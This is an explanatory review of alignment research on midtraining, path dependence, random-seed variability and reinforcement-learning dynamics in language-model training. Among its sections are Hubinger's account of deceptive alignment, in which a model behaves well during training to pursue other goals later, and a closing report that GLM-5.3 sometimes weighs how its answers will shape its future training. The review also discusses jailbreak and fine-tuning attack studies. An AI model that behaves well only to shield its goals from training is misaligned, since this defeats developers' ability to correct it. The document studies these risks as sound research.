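Midtraining would be especially useful if it taught behavior that developers can't demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models only on assignments that followed the charter. Five of the charter's seven rules decided the outcome in these assignments, and the other two never did. All the models learned those five rules, with or without charter midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B.

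Part of the benefit came from worked examples in the midtraining documents. When the researchers replaced these with general descriptions for Gemma 3 12B and fine-tuned it on ambiguous assignments, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the examples. The control followed it 22% of the time, so descriptions alone had an effect, but a much smaller one.

Later training can also weaken a behavior without contradicting it. In a second setting, the team trained models on documents about an invented language, Python 4, then fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its unusual rules and left out four others. Before this fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air applied the omitted rules in about 75% of tests designed to require them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, it applied them in 50%. The model may have learned from the examples that Python 4 programs don't use those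 rules.

#### Reinforcement learning

The effect of midtraining was also smaller when the team replaced SFT with GRPO on ambiguous assignments. For this experiment, the team used a different model, Gemma 4 26B, and added the parameter changes from midtraining to the public instruction-tuned version. Charter midtraining increased charter choices by 34% after SFT but only 8% after GRPO without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, midtraining had a moderate effect at first, which shrank slightly during GRPO. The model often used ideas from the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then still chose the cheapest crew.

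This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that improvements last through reinforcement learning. Anthropic rewarded harmless behavior, whereas these rewards were compatible with both motives and the model already favored profit. Reinforcement learning works with the answers a model already gives, so it can strengthen that preference even when the reward favors neither motive.

### Questions that later training leaves open

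Both the proponents' results and the stress tests suggest that early training matters most where later data don't determine how the model should behave. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the documents affected choices that the later safety examples barely addressed. Anthropic found the largest problems in situations its chat data did not cover. In the dispatch experiments, midtraining largely determined the model's motive when every fine-tuning example was ambiguous, but a few informative examples were enough to override that motive.

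In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained it on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about either well-behaved or misaligned AIs, and compared both versions with a model that skipped this step. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training that could have overridden the documents' effect.

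On questions like those in the documents, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In most chat tests, models trained on either kind of document scored similarly, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. In agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. A document's effect therefore also depends on how closely it resembles the situation where the model has to act. OpenAI suggests that documents about either kind of AI may simply make alignment more prominent to the model, which would explain why stories of misbehavior sometimes helped.

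Later training data usually specify how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness more fully than earlier data do. Standard post-training includes thousands of examples of both answering and refusing, so it should have more influence than earlier documents on familiar requests. Early training could matter more for unusual requests and tool use, or after a customer fine-tunes the model on unrelated data. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for example, inserting reflections on safety into pretraining text substantially reduced the success of later fine-tuning attacks.

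The midtraining studies mostly measured misconduct by AI agents or choices between motives, so they provide little evidence about the operating point between harmful compliance and over-refusal. Baines and colleagues did measure refusals in GLM-4.5-Air, and found that after midtraining on dispatch documents it refused somewhat more harmless requests, while its refusal of unsafe ones barely changed. A direct test would divide a fixed set of safety data between midtraining and fine-tuning in several proportions, then measure harmful compliance and over-refusal before and after further training on harmless tasks.

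## Path dependence and reproducibility

Researchers who compare two data ratios or two training orders often train only one model with each and attribute any difference between the models to the ratio or order. This assumes that training again with the same ratio or order would produce much the same model.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training. (Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead training to one solution rather than another when several fit the data equally well.) The definition covers at least four kinds of sensitivity.

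| Sensitivity to | What differs between two runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | Only the random numbers that set any new parameters and shuffle the examples | Running one fine-tuning recipe twice |
| Order | The sequence of the same data | Harmlessness before or after helpfulness |
| Early stages | Something early on, with identical training afterwards | Different midtraining documents, then the same fine-tuning |
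| The model's own output | The answers the model happens to write, which become its training data | Reinforcement learning |

A training recipe can be sensitive to one source of variation, such as data order, but not to another, such as the random seed. For example, training on long separate blocks of helpfulness and harmlessness data could produce very different models depending on which block came first, even if each order produced the same model with every seed.

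### Stable across seeds, but easy to redirect

A commenter on the post described a small network with 500 neurons per layer that learned to separate two classes of points. Ordinary training and training with an L1 penalty, which discourages large parameters, gave different boundaries between the classes. When the penalty applied only for about the first 100 steps, the network settled on a boundary that ordinary training does not produce and kept it for at least 5,000 more steps.

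In an invented example, a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss is (θ² − 1)², which is equally low at −1 and +1. The random seed sets the starting value of θ between 0.3 and 0.7. Before the main training, the model takes a few steps on another objective with loss ½(θ + 1)², which pulls θ toward −1. The learning rate is 0.1 throughout.

| Early steps on the other objective | Final θ from 0.3 | Final θ from 0.5 | Final θ from 0.7 |
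|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The recipe is perfectly reproducible with either no early steps or six, but taking six small steps reverses the result. The seed matters only at intermediate numbers of early steps that leave some runs on each side of zero. Two early steps have no lasting effect, because the main training undoes them.

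Commenters disagreed about whether to call this path dependence. The reader with the L1 example argued that a process could send all but one in 10¹⁵ random starting points to the same result and still count as path-dependent, because a simple intervention could reach the exception. Another commenter accepted the facts but rejected the label because the path makes no difference in the runs that normally occur. Developers need to know both how much results vary across seeds, which limits how small a difference between recipes they can detect, and how results respond to deliberate changes, which limits how much control they have.

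### The arguments for high and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes and remain mostly agnostic about which is closer to reality.

| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the mechanisms a network learns early affect the final model? | Yes, strongly | No, and the order of learning makes no difference |
| Do similar runs agree? | No, because small details change the early mechanisms | Yes, they reach essentially the same result |
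| Does a test halfway through training predict the final model? | Yes, because broad properties stay roughly constant | No, because they often change drastically late on |
| Do early mechanisms survive? | Yes, and the final model still uses them | No, better mechanisms replace them |
| Can a fixed rule, such as "the simplest solution wins", predict the result? | No, one has to follow the order of learning | Possibly |

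The answers in each column need not go together. Hebbar and Hubinger group them because they suspect, without proof, that they correlate.

One possible reason for high path dependence is that a feature learned early can remove the gradient that would have built a better one. Suppose a model first learns to refuse any request containing "kill", and this rule gets almost every training example right. Little loss then remains to push the model toward judging intent. However, networks have so many parameters that low-loss paths may connect almost any two solutions, which would reduce path dependence by letting training move from a poor early solution to a better one.

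In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) gives evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cites a study in which copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently. Reinforcement learning also often succeeds in one run and fails in the next with an identical setup. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a long time before learning an exact method. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared the solutions that gradient descent finds with those found by drawing random parameters and keeping the networks that fit the data. Both methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the route taken by gradient descent matters little. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence, but allowed for many cases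 in between.

None of this evidence transfers easily to the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Grokking requires very long training, whereas developers usually stop fine-tuning early. One commenter on the first post also noted that developers train large models with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent, and that AdamW's weight decay also affects the solution.

Other commenters questioned whether the debate has a single answer. Robert Kirk argued that path dependence probably varies between training processes, and Hubinger agreed. Kirk added that low path dependence is especially hard to establish because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on almost all inputs. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that induction heads, mechanisms that help a model continue repeated patterns, appear at about the same point in training across many model sizes.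 Another commenter suggested that path dependence might be low for the loss but moderate to high for specific behaviors. Later experiments with repeated runs fit that suggestion well.

The success of model merging suggests that fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model often end up in the same connected region of good solutions. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) suggests that models fine-tuned on the same data can land in separate regions, each with its own way of generalizing. Therefore, even if two copies merge successfully, a third run may land in a different region.

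#### Consequences for alignment

High path dependence would make early safety work more valuable. Developers could test a model halfway through training, while it is simpler and easier to understand, or correct a problem early, and expect the results to last. But another company that followed nearly the same recipe might get a model with different values, so companies might have to copy a safe procedure exactly.

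Under low path dependence, companies with similar training recipes would get similar models, but late changes could erase early corrections and invalidate early tests. In the midtraining experiments, early documents largely determined a model's motive, but then a few contrary examples overrode it, so the results fit neither extreme.

Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. Such a model would behave the same in training as one with good values, so predicting which one training produces depends on inductive biases. If path dependence is high, Hubinger asks how many steps lead to each kind of model and how much each step improves performance. If it is low, he asks which kind is simpler. He argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning, but few measurements in seed studies bear on that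 claim, because they test behavior that researchers can already observe.

### How data select a solution

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, emphasize the data more than the path training takes. They argue that patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, which determines how it generalizes. Most alignment methods change the data and so affect this structure only indirectly. Two networks can also perform equally well on the training data using different internal mechanisms, then behave differently on new requests.

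They draw on singular learning theory, which studies learning as Bayesian inference. After n examples, the theory approximately favors the solution with the lower value of

n × average loss + λ log n,

where λ measures the solution's complexity. The first term grows faster, so a simple but slightly inaccurate solution can win with little data and lose with more.

Suppose the keyword rule "refuse anything with the word *kill*" has an average loss 0.01 higher than a rule that considers intent, but its λ is lower by 10. With n examples, the keyword rule is favored as long as 0.01 × n is less than 10 × log n, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. At 1,000 examples, the two quantities are 10 and 69, so the keyword rule is strongly favored.

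The order of the examples does not appear in the formula, so this account is closer to low path dependence. The preferred solution can still change during training if later steps of gradient descent resemble Bayesian inference with more data, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize. They acknowledge that gradient descent may not find the preferred solution. The formula also barely distinguishes between solutions with the same loss and complexity, so the random seed could determine which one training reaches.

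### Repeated fine-tuning runs

Researchers knew by 2020 that fine-tuned language models could be sensitive to the random seed, but many did not check for it. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites Steven Bethard's 2022 review of 85 language-processing papers, which found that more than half used seeds in potentially risky ways and that 24 relied on one fixed seed.

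Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on each of 13 standard tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy, as they calculated it, ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.22 on another. Accuracy tended to vary less on tasks with larger training sets, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

Models with similar average accuracy still disagreed on individual questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two models gave different answers to about 5% of questions on average. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they disagreed on 21%. Two versions of an assistant could likewise have the same over-refusal rate while declining different requests.

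In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets with no safety questions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised average harmfulness substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase was less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama scored 0.73 or 0.82 after four passes through one dataset, depending on the seed. Some of that gap could come from the evaluation, because this comparison used a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes the answers random. To check for this, Fraser and colleagues tested one trained model five times, and the scores varied enough to affect a researcher's interpretation.

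Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges over five seeds overlapped considerably, so a researcher who tested only one seed might have found the opposite.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found the same problem after they had drawn conclusions. They had fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new datasets to improve accuracy. Then they trained one configuration, a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, three times with different seeds.

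| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. They put variation from training at roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, which comes from testing on a limited number of questions. This compares a range with a margin of error, which are different measures of spread. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 across seeds. Error bars that cover only the test questions therefore omit the larger source of uncertainty.

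All three models did reason in Greek, and their typical reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. In one comparison, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its performance on false and undecidable statements didn't change. The researchers attribute this to a shift in the model's default answer from "true" to "unknown", rather than a loss of ability. A similar shift between answering and refusing would move a model along the tradeoff between harmful compliance and over-refusal. The comparison involved no safety data, but the result is a good reason to measure both in every repeated run.

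### Repeated alignment runs

Most seed studies start from one pretrained model, so they can't measure how much pretraining contributes to differences between models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 75 models with 1 billion parameters, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 data recipes with three seeds per recipe. It applies the same SFT and DPO, including safety data, to each model with two post-training seeds, producing 150 models.

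For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they sampled 20 answers from every model and measured how often the model failed to refuse. They then calculated how closely these rates agreed from prompt to prompt for each pair of models.

| Difference between two models | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed, same data recipe | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 |

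A model's particular weaknesses thus depended far more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data. The post-training seed, which only changed the order of examples within a stage, barely affected them. The pattern also held in smaller models and when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data.

Even using the same seed did not guarantee the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, with the same starting parameters, data and data order as the original. The new models agreed with the original and with each other barely more than models with different seeds did. Graphics processors don't always carry out a calculation in exactly the same way, and tiny numerical differences can grow over a long run.

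How often a model failed to refuse depended more on the data. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the average rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%, though the intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the recipe). A recipe can therefore largely determine a model's average harmlessness without determining which harmful requests it answers. Chang and colleagues analyzed only refusals of harmful requests, so it remains open whether over-refusal is reproducible.

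Several teams have recently repeated only the safety training. *DACE* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and compares this method with an earlier one, MAGIC, using three seeds each on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the safety advantage was 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds, but the methods' ranking on compliance with benign requests was noise.

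*HARC* (2026) reports that its gains in resisting attacks held across three seeds, with over-refusal no higher than in the original models. Each baseline was run with only one seed, so its variation across seeds is unknown. *SHARD* (2026) sampled new answers five times from the same trained models because retraining every model with several seeds would have cost too much. The paper acknowledges that this does not replace retraining.

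### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether raising the share of safety data from 10% to 15% reduces harmful compliance. Let σ be the standard deviation across seeds, n the number of runs with each mixture, and Δ the true difference between the mixtures. The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the two averages estimates Δ with a standard error of σ√(2/n).

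By the usual 5% standard, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have a 90% chance of passing that test, the true difference must be another 1.28 standard errors larger. This gives Δ = 3.24 × σ√(2/n), or

n = 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)².

If σ is 2 percentage points and the true difference is 3, then n = 2 × 2.16² = 9.3. The developer needs 10 runs with each mixture, or 20 in total.

| True difference, with σ = 2 points | Runs per mixture |
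|---|---|
| 1 point | 84 |
| 2 points | 21 |
| 3 points | 10 |
| 5 points | 4 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula with their σ of 4.4 points. They would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points, and both were more than they could run.

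The calculation also depends on knowing σ, which a few runs estimate poorly. From three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos could conclude only that σ was probably between 2.3 and 27.7 points. For their largest effect, the formula gives 3 runs per recipe at the lower limit and about 400 at the upper limit. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but theirs look more like two typical runs and one failure. If a third of all runs failed this way, a developer who tried three seeds would see no failure 30% of the time.

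A simpler check, which doesn't require σ, is whether every run with one mixture beats every run with the other. If the mixtures were equivalent, this would happen in one direction or the other once in 10 comparisons with three runs each, and once in 35 with four. *SafeEvo* (2026), for example, fine-tuned only the part of Llama it had identified as important for safety, and compared this with fine-tuning random parts of the same size. The worst run with the chosen part had an attack success rate of 8.81, below the best of 18 random runs at 11.32. If all four training seeds count as independent runs, chance alone would separate the groups this way about once in 7,300 comparisons.

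#### Claims from a single seed

With one run per recipe, a difference between two recipes is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation across runs of the same recipe. If σ is 2 points, the threshold is 5.5 points, more than the largest effect of order in Bhandari and colleagues' DPO experiments (3.8 points). The 77-point fall in charter-following in the dispatch experiment would exceed the threshold unless σ were more than about 28 points. Single-seed results can therefore be good evidence for large effects but not for rankings of methods that differ by a point or two.

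The standard deviation between runs, σ, varies across experiments. In the most extreme case in Fraser and colleagues' study, five runs spanned 9 points. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3σ on average, so σ was roughly 4 points. Two runs in that setting would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be distinguishable from run-to-run variation. Results varied less in the study's other settings.

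The number of runs needed also depends on whether the developer wants to generalize to one base model or to any newly pretrained model. Chang and colleagues' estimates imply that repeating only post-training captures 19% of the variance, while repeating pretraining as well captures 51%. A claim about a recipe on any newly pretrained model would therefore need about 2.7 times as many runs as a claim about one particular base model. Few teams can repeat pretraining, but testing several existing base models would give some idea of whether a result carries over. This is worthwhile because identical rewards reduced mathematical accuracy in some base models but not others.

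Using the same seeds for both mixtures can reduce the number of runs needed, but only if a seed that raises one result tends to raise the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs, the developer needs half as many runs as with independent seeds.

### When the model writes its own training data

Because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, a chance event early in training can change the data the model trains on later. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems.

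Suppose a model gives a useful, safe partial answer to a certain kind of request 1% of the time, and early training samples 160 answers to such requests. In about 20% of runs, none of these answers is a partial one, so there is none to reward. In the other runs, GRPO can make partial answers more common, which creates more chances to reward them later. Some runs might then settle on partial answers and others on plain refusals, even though the prompts and rewards are identical.

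Reinforcement learning can also change traits that the reward ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. Lu and Jiang's covariance law has the same form, with reward in place of reproductive success. A trait becomes more common if answers that show it tend to earn more reward, even if the trait itself isn't what earned it. In models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

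Chance can create a covariance between a trait and reward. If two of eight answers earn a reward and both happen to end with a warning, while only one of the other six does, the update makes warnings more common. These accidents should roughly cancel out over many batches, but if warnings become nearly universal during a run, there are few answers without them left to reinforce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another quantitative framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

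A model's existing values could also influence what it learns next if it anticipates how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports signs of such reasoning in ordinary behavioral tests at the safety organization Apollo Research. Without being prompted about training, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its answers might be used as training data and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account in its decisions.

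In these examples, the model appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. The same reasoning could help a model with bad goals keep them, by behaving well while training could still change it. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from transcripts of the finished model, so it can't establish whether this reasoning affected how any training run turned out. They recommend searching for the reasoning in models' answers throughout training, because a model that had successfully protected its goals might look well aligned at the end.
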